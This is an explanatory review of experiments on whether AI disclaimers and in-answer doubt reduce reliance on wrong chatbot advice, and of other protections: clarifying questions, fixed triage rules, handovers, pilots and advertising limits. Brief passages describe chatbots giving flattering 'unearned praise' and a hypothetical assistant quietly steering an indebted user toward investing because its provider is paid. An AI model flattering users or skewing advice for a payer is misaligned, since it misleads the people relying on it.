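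Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyer's, and a second experiment with 78 people had the same result. Those who did know were equally willing to act on ChatGPT's advice and the lawyer's, the researchers report in an article republished by Stuff. Naming the source may therefore have removed the AI's advantage without giving the lawyer one. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and scored 0.59 on average, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

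The AI may have led partly because of its style, since it used more complex language while the lawyers wrote more simply and at greater length. The ratings measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether acting would have helped, so they don't show that people were wrong to like the AI's advice. The results do suggest that telling people with a legal problem that an answer comes from an AI does little to deter them from acting on it.

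### Notices about mistakes and second opinions

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested almost exactly the notice that ChatGPT users see. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. All the students could then change their answers.

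They did so in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title presents this as a failure, but the warning had very little room to reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT. Without it, students already rejected ChatGPT's view about 85% of the time and gave it only half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments. The researchers suggest that the students' faith in ChatGPT was near its minimum. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

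The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so changing a diagnosis was not a mistake here either. The experiment therefore measured how far students took advice, but not whether they could resist wrong advice. The warning may have made them think harder. Of the students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

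The public may be less sceptical than medical students. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) studied a more ordinary group of 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland. The participants read 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. For the seven replies with a disclaimer, the share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. The highest share for a reply without a disclaimer was also about 89%.

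The content of the reply probably explains much of that range. The 89% figure came after a chatbot told someone with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. More than three-quarters of participants thought the advice was inaccurate, so many of them would presumably have wanted a second opinion even without the disclaimer. The 50% figure came after accurate advice about a rash.

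This study cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Everyone saw the same replies in the same order, and the researchers did not randomise who saw a disclaimer. An AI tool had also written the disclaimers with different wording each time, so some were statements of status and others were referrals. The results mainly suggest that people respond to the advice itself. Participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower than in accurate advice on a seven-point scale. But when a chatbot wrongly put a headache with disturbed vision down to eye strain or dehydration, 36% thought the advice was accurate.

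### Warnings inside the answer

Warnings that formed part of the answer had more encouraging results. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a made-up AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

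One group saw the answers unchanged. For two other groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI.

| Share of answers | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
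| Same as the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, and both differences were statistically significant. The impersonal version had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The last two rows are the most interesting because they separate right advice from wrong, though they come from an exploratory analysis. People who saw first-person doubt rejected wrong advice more often and did no worse overall when the advice was right. The same pattern produced the £160 gain in the investment example.

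When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. The expressions of doubt also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The researchers had placed them at random, so they appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. In the first-person group, people were correct 89% of the time when a right answer expressed doubt and 93% when it did not. In the impersonal group, the figures were 83% and 95%.

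This is also the only one of these experiments that recorded in any detail whether people checked the AI's answers. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. These self-reports may not be accurate. Depending on the group, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read just the titles of the links. The people who told the FCA that they had compared an AI's financial advice with other information may also have overstated how much they checked.

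Companies have a reason to dislike this kind of warning. People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less inclined to use it again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

People may not read milder wording as doubt. Denecke and Gabarron found that participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it hedged. For example, many people would find "It's probably just eye strain" reassuring despite the "probably".

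*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer that was the same every time. The researchers asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice based on GPT-4o's answers (August 2024 version), and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so it was wrong about half the time on the logic questions. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to one's own problem, because the AI might lack context.

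On the logic questions, this disclaimer seems to have improved appropriate reliance. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, those with the disclaimer followed good advice more often (71% of the time, compared with 66% without it) and bad advice less often (44%, compared with 56%). At those rates, people in the investment example would gain about £100 each with the disclaimer and £17 without it.

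The statistical support for this is weak. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the first rate by the second, and the disclaimer raised that ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But they tested the ratio 12 times, for three interventions and several ways of scoring the answers, and this was the only significant result. If none of the interventions had any effect, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. These tests overlap, so the true figure is different, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

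In the jar task, the disclaimer made people move less towards whatever the AI suggested, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad. This is the same general caution that saved £4 in the investment example.

A classroom experiment at the University of Toronto had results similar to those from the logic questions. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave computer science students a tutor built on GPT-4 (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The students answered a question about databases, consulted the tutor and then revised their answers. For about half of the 199 who completed the assignment, the tutor ended its replies by mentioning its limitations and asking them to check its accuracy.

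The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by consulting it, and became more confident in their answers. Those who saw the warnings lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the rest, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the warnings also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

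If the difference is real, the warnings cut the damage by nearly two-thirds, which would be impressive for a single sentence. But the tutor mostly misled students, so anything that made them ignore it would have raised their marks. The experiment cannot show whether the warnings would also have made students ignore a good tutor.

### What separates these from a fixed banner

The table sorts the experiments by what they measured.

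| Study | Warning | Trust | Checking | Following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Banner about flattery | Slightly lower | Not measured | No reliable change in stated judgement or intentions |
| Greussing and colleagues | Notice about data sources | No reliable change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Name of the source | Not measured | Not measured | Equal willingness to act on AI and lawyer |
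| Kıyak and colleagues | Prominent error warning | Not measured | Not measured | No change |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Varied disclaimers in replies | Not isolated | Mixed, stated intentions only | Not isolated |
| Kim and colleagues | Doubt at the start of an answer | Lower | More searches, by people's own account | Less agreement, mainly with wrong answers |
| Bo and colleagues (logic and jars) | Reminder after each answer | Advice rated less helpful | Not measured | Better on one task of two |
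| Bo and colleagues (classroom) | Reminder in the tutor's replies | No reliable change | Not measured | Smaller loss of marks, just short of significance |

A warning's position can explain at most part of these results. People see a warning inside the answer as they read the advice, whereas they can ignore a banner above the chat or a notice before it. But the reminder about jellybeans was inside the answer too, and the medical students' warning was hard to miss.

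Another explanation fits the results better, though it comes from looking at a handful of studies after the fact. The warnings helped when people could check the answer themselves. Someone in doubt about a medical fact could search for it, and someone in doubt about a logic question could reread it. But people couldn't look up the number of jellybeans in a photograph, whether a quarrel was their own fault, or which of two equally plausible diagnoses was right.

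If this is right, a warning under financial advice will help users catch some errors but not others. A user can look up an interest rate or a tax allowance, but the woman with the flat deposit can't look up a question the assistant failed to ask.

Selectivity might also matter. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only half the answers expressed doubt, which made them stand out. The doubt helped even though the researchers had placed it at random, and doubt that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more. Suppose the investment assistant expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and doubt halves reliance from 80% to 40%. The average loss of £40 becomes a gain of £62. If the assistant expressed doubt about every answer, and people still took it just as seriously, they would lose £20 on average.

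This depends on whether the assistant can detect when it is likely to be wrong. That may be feasible for an obscure fact, but it is harder when the advice is sound for most people and wrong for this person. An assistant that hasn't been told about the flat has no particular basis for flagging its advice as uncertain. The most it could do is name the condition, for example that the recommendation holds only if she won't need the money for five years, which is more useful to her than "I'm not sure".

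The helpful warnings also had advantages they would lose in ordinary use. In the logic and classroom experiments, people had to answer alone before they saw any advice, so they had their own opinion to fall back on. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a pension transfer often has none. The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than people would tolerate in practice, which left more mistakes for a warning to prevent. People had little chance to get used to the warnings, since those answering the logic questions and judging the jars saw Bo and colleagues' disclaimer only four times.

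### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments followed people over months of decisions with real losses. The largest sum at stake was a bonus of 26 cents, for the logic questions and the jars. The students risked some extra course credit, and everyone else answered questions about imaginary problems or reported their intentions. People might take a warning more seriously when their own savings are at risk, or less seriously because by then they have seen it many times and badly want an answer.

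The experiments also leave out the typical failure of tailored advice, which is advice that is true in general but unsuitable for the user because of something they had not mentioned. The bad advice in the experiments contained a false statement, a faulty inference or unearned praise. The reminder on the logic questions comes closest to addressing this failure, since it told users that the AI might lack information about their context. That wording suits financial advice much better than "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does, but the study tested it on puzzles, where users had no relevant context to add.

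None of these experiments showed one group a warning in a banner and another group the same words inside the answer, and none tested a notice about recourse, although many people are mistaken about what recourse they have. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the advice within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people are naturally more careful with a chatbot's medical advice than with its travel tips.

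The models are also old. Copilot's answers date from July 2023, the classroom tutor from spring 2024, and the two versions of GPT-4o from August and November 2024. Current assistants make fewer factual errors, so a disclaimer that was mildly useful in 2023 could be mildly harmful now, even if people respond to it the same way. In the investment example, general caution saved people money when the advice was right 90% of the time but cost them money when it was right 98% of the time.

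A realistic trial would have to be large. Researchers couldn't ethically give people bad financial advice on purpose, so they would have to wait for an assistant to make mistakes. Suppose a notice reduced how often people follow wrong advice from 80% to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the trial would need about 440 people who received wrong advice in each group, with and without the notice. If one answer in ten is wrong, it would need nearly 9,000 users in total, as well as experts to judge every answer and a way to find out what each person did with their money. An AI company could easily find the users and randomise the notice, but it would need their permission to track what they did with their money.

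## Protections that do more than warn

If an assistant tells the woman with the deposit for a flat to buy shares, a notice under the answer can at best make her doubt the advice. The assistant would help her more by asking when she needs the money and recommending nothing until she replies.

### Asking before advising

UK investment firms have to work this way, and robo-advisers do it with a questionnaire. In medicine, missing facts can make a model much less accurate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that, depending on the measure, a mid-sized Qwen model scored 0.58 to 0.69 on medical questions when it had limited information about the patient, and 0.86 to 0.91 when it had full information. Asking good questions could raise its score by more than 20 points.

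Models often fail to ask for the information they need. *CARE-Bench* tested 11 models on patient messages and found that only 33.5% of answers asked for more information when that was the right step, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. In the demonstration by Hua and colleagues, a short instruction removed early advice every time. The results may differ because that instruction told the models to ask first, while "action-oriented" could push a model towards recommending something.

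Letting a model ask for more information does not guarantee better answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested models that could diagnose a patient, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. It used 50 synthetic cases, each at four levels of completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the complete cases, when there was nothing left to find out. It went on to diagnose 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after receiving one picked at random, but its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate. The option to ask or defer prevented some wrong diagnoses, but also some correct ones.

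One remedy is to ask the questions whose answers matter most. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that lists the explanations consistent with a message and asks for the missing fact that would best distinguish them. It stops when another question would not help. For the woman with the deposit, "When will you need this money?" would probably come well before "How do you feel about risk?"

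Another protection is to have the model handle the language while fixed rules choose the recommendation. *ALLMTS* (2026) has a model pick one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and work through its questions, and the first "yes" determines how urgently the patient needs care. On 566 synthetic scenarios, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a model working alone. On a subset of 50, models working alone recommended too much care in up to half of the cases, and the guideline system in at most 2%. The test favours the system, because its developers designed the scenarios around specific guideline questions. The system also starts from intake notes, so someone still has to collect the facts from the patient.

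Answering questions takes time, and users may ignore them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports four studies of Google's "Wayfinding AI", which asks about a person's circumstances. In one early version the questions sat inside long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One thought they were rhetorical. The final version put the questions in a separate column. When 130 people compared it with an ordinary assistant, they found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary assistant.

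Two more messages seem like little effort for advice on £11,000. But the study measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and investors in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues were about as satisfied with an adviser that knew nothing about them as with one that knew something about them.

### Helping users catch mistakes

A company that knows where its assistant tends to fail could tell users when it matters. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this with about 200 people who spotted fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images or birds, with help from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was 95% on most items but only 20% or 40% on two difficult kinds, and some participants saw a note giving its accuracy on those.

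The notes worked best for telling apart two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse at this than people with no AI, and the note removed that disadvantage. For fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the difficult items. This is odd because if the AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, people can be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Participants apparently didn't do this, so a useful note should also include instructions on what to do.

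People with the AI and the notes did better than people without AI on the review and bird tasks, but not significantly better than people with the AI alone. Part of the gain came from people relying more on the AI where there was no note, which is sensible only if the AI's advice in those cases is good. Unlike the expressions of doubt that Kim and colleagues tested, the notes did not make people less willing to use the system again.

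Another approach is to make users think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to reduce a meal's carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient. Some got the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or request it. When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrates, 48% of the second group followed it, compared with 64% of the first.

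| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient to replace |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| AI suggestion and explanation at once | 8% |
| AI with a step that made people think | 27% |

The extra step recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to the bad advice, but it made the system feel more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most clearly, though they liked it less than the simpler version. Someone with an unfamiliar rash may have no first opinion to give. But asking the woman "What are you planning to do with the money, and when?" would make her think and lead her to tell the assistant about the flat.

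Links to sources make some errors easier to find. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, while an explanation alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But assistants have often invoked authority without giving users a way to check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found that 31.9% of answers in chats from 2023 to 2025 invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, although some links may be missing from the saved records. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies, but the records don't include what they checked elsewhere.

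Making answers easy to check doesn't help people who never check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some people checked whatever the chatbot said and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer. People also agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm style.

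Participants earned only £0.10 per question for trivia such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, so participants who never checked might have been more careful when making a decision about a pension. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. Unlike a web page, a second assistant might also ask the question that the first one failed to ask.

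### Warnings tied to one answer

Safety Nudges, a browser extension, uses a second AI model to read each answer and flag specific problems, such as overconfidence or a possibly invented fact. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, 2026) tried it with 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks, hiding the flags in the first week and showing them in the second.

Of the 45 users, 44 said that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the problem answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Direct challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell. The study had no control group, so other differences between the weeks could have affected these figures.

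The extension flagged about 44% of answers in the second week, so a flag does little to set an answer apart. The share was even higher in conversations about physical health (69%) and personal finance (58%). Missing flags may be more dangerous. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", but in the developers' own test the checker matched human labels of whether a conversation had a problem only 75% of the time. A second human matched those labels 71% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what deserves a flag.

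### Passing urgent cases to a person

Referring the user to a human professional can limit the damage from a mistake that neither the assistant nor the user notices. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, England's urgent but non-emergency health line. The NHS tool missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, which ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised. But it told the patient to speak to an NHS 111 nurse, who might have caught the error. Five emergencies are too few to rank the three tools.

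A patient who is told to "see a doctor" has to find one, describe everything again and perhaps wait a week. A handover connects the patient to somebody and passes on the conversation, but it takes a lot of staff time. Ten minutes with a nurse for each of a million conversations a year would take about 167,000 hours, the work of more than 100 full-time nurses. The assistant must therefore be selective about which patients it hands over, or someone with a stroke will have to wait behind worried people with minor problems.

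### Testing outcomes and reporting harm

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups do worse. General-purpose assistants fall outside it, but their providers could also compare outcomes between groups. If an assistant gave suitable advice to 95% of 900 ordinary users and 60% of 100 vulnerable ones, the overall rate would be 91.5%, which looks good even though 40 of the vulnerable users got unsuitable advice.

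Kempermann and her co-authors have shown how to find such gaps with few resources. A serious version would need to test finished conversations as well as single answers, keep up with new models, and have professionals check the scores. Mills lists outcome testing among the areas where AI creates new or greater risks for firms, especially when models change quickly.

Testing can't catch every problem, so companies also need to learn from real cases. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the FDA when its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The provider of an assistant that isn't a medical device has no equivalent duty, and rarely learns what happened to the user after the advice. Doctors, debt advisers and users could report bad advice to a shared register, and the provider could keep a log of the conversation, the model version and any records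 the assistant used.

Such logs would record people's illnesses and debts, so a leak could do more harm than many wrong answers. The logs could be useful even if they were kept only briefly and access was strictly limited. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had to pay people for their chat histories to find out how often ChatGPT overlooked known facts. OpenAI could run a similar check with its users' permission.

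### Supervised trials in Utah

Some protections need to be tested with real clients, which is hard when the law forbids the service. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a pilot programme that waives rules for approved companies offering legal services. The programme monitors three kinds of harm: a client gets a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fails to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys a service they did not need. These harms are much closer to what clients care about than whether the adviser has a licence.

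Utah has since extended the approach to medicine. It was the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it would not intervene. The company Doctronic runs the pilot, and Utah's medical board wants it to stop.

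The state has expanded the programme anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators.

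Outside evaluation matters because the state and the companies both want the pilots to succeed. Patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected, which is the strongest reason to take the board's objection seriously. The results will apply only to similar services. A patient who renews a prescription already has a diagnosis and a drug that a doctor chose, so a good record with renewals would be little evidence of how well a chatbot handles a new symptom.

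### Insurance, complaints and a public service

A complaints route helps after the harm. A user with a right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service would not have to pay a lawyer to sue over £3,300, and regulators could see from the complaints which mistakes recur. If providers also had to carry insurance, as regulated financial advisers in the UK do, victims could collect compensation even if a small provider had failed. Insurers would have a reason to charge less for assistants with good test results.

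The drawback is that providers might restrict their answers. A company that earns nothing from a free user but could owe her £3,300 has a strong reason to stop discussing investments with free users. A cap on awards or an industry-wide levy would reduce that pressure, though a cap would leave the worst-affected users partly uncompensated.

Mills proposes another way to protect people who can't pay. His seventh recommendation is that the FCA consider bringing together government, consumer groups and firms to develop a free AI service for financial information, guidance and support. It would draw on trusted sources and connect people to debt advice, pension guidance and complaints bodies. The Money and Pensions Service might run it. He worries that otherwise the best AI will require a subscription or be tied to commercial interests.

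A public service would have no reason to sell the woman a fund. It would still have to ask about her flat, and people would have to choose it over the assistant already on their phones. Mills does not specify the funding or the exact scope. If the service were allowed to give only guidance, it could not tell the man with the fifteen-year horizon which fund to buy.

### Advertising and loyalty

An assistant can ask every relevant question and still favour whoever pays its provider. The 61-year-old who owes £12,000 on his credit cards might use an assistant whose provider earns £50 when a user opens an investment account and nothing when a user pays off a card. The assistant could steer him towards investing without lying, by mentioning it a little more often or raising the debt a little later. Each answer might look reasonable alone, so an auditor would have to compare thousands of answers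 with and without the payment to find the bias.

OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers. It shows ads on the Free and Go plans and chooses them by the topic of the current conversation, not by past chats or memories, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* reports that one system writes the reply and another selects the ads. In the second system, a language model interprets the chat and nominates ads, which then go through an auction, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

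This separation should prevent the crudest bias, where an advertiser pays to appear in the recommendation. But an ad can still undermine a sound answer. ChatGPT might tell the man to pay off his credit cards first, and an ad for an investment app could appear underneath. The personal facts used to tailor the answer can also make the ad more persuasive. The company also still has an interest in which conversations people have, since advertisers will pay more for some subjects than for others.

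OpenAI now allows some ads about health and money, which were previously off limits, and it changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. A user could then move, within ChatGPT, from an assistant with no stake in the sale to an agent that works for the seller. If the change is easy to miss, some users will mistake the seller's advice for ChatGPT's.

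Advertising also pays for free access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's ad business reaches 89 countries and had hit $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August. Without ads, some users might lose the assistant. But ads expose people on the cheapest plans, many of whom can't afford a human adviser, to conflicts of interest that subscribers on more expensive plans avoid.

A more ambitious answer is to make AI providers owe their users fiduciary duties. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies should be "information fiduciaries", somewhat like doctors and lawyers, when they collect sensitive information from people who depend on them. He later extended the idea to companies that use AI. A provider with this duty could not use what the man says about his debts to steer him into a worse deal. It could probably still show him ads, depending on how strictly the law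 defined loyalty.

The main objection comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen, who wrote in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders. If a company makes its money by influencing users on behalf of advertisers, a duty to put users first conflicts with its whole business. Courts might then settle for a weak duty that changes little but makes the company look trustworthy. Balkin replies that the law can rank the duties, so that directors may pursue profit only in ways that respect users.

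The example of investment advisers gives Balkin some support, since many are companies with shareholders and still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. But their clients usually pay for the advice, and the duty covers a defined service, whereas a chatbot's user may pay nothing and ask about a pension, a recipe and a divorce in one evening. A narrower rule seems easier to enforce. It would bar payments from affecting what an assistant recommends about health, law or money, and let outside auditors test this. The rule would not cover ads shown beside the answer, so those would need separate limits. Requiring loyalty would not prevent honest mistakes either.

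### A user with new chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes, "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Work has been awful. Is this anxiety?" He doesn't mention that he takes medicine for heart disease. The NHS tells people to call 999 for sudden chest pain that makes the chest feel tight or heavy, so he should call now.

Models can get this kind of case wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient who mentioned chest tightness, anxiety and heart disease in one message. The model focused on anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared, which clinicians judged a mistake. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists similar errors, including one in which a chatbot postponed a heart check to a future appointment for someone who had severe chest tightness every day. The models that Hua and colleagues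 tested were more careful with a patient who wrote only "chest hurt", so the innocent explanation seems to contribute to the errors.

| Measure | Would it get him to call today? |
|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | Probably not, since he already expects anxiety |
| Asking about illnesses and medicines | Probably, if he answers, but it could cost time |
| Fixed rules for chest symptoms | Probably, because tightness triggers the advice whatever he blames it on |
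| Note that the assistant underrates chest pain in stressed people | Possibly, if it also tells him to call |
| Making him decide first | Probably not, and it could commit him to "anxiety" |
| Link to NHS advice on chest pain | Only if he opens it |
| Flag on the answer | Possibly, but a missing flag could reassure him |
| Immediate connection to an emergency operator | Very likely |
| Outcome tests and incident reports | Only if earlier cases had led to a fix |
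| Insurance and a complaints route | No, though his family might get compensation |
| Limits on advertising | Rarely, though an ad for a meditation app could support the wrong explanation |

Fixed rules and a handover work best because neither relies on the user to doubt the answer. The user's theory about the cause is also less likely to change what fixed rules recommend. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, remarks that played down the symptoms could change the tool's recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care.

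Asking questions first would have saved the woman's deposit, but the man with chest pain may need help before he can answer three questions. The assistant should tell him to call 999 in its first sentence, then ask about heart disease and medicines while he waits for the ambulance. Some people who send the same message will turn out to have anxiety and will have called an ambulance unnecessarily. Emergency services already accept unnecessary calls for chest pain, but they could not accept them for every headache.
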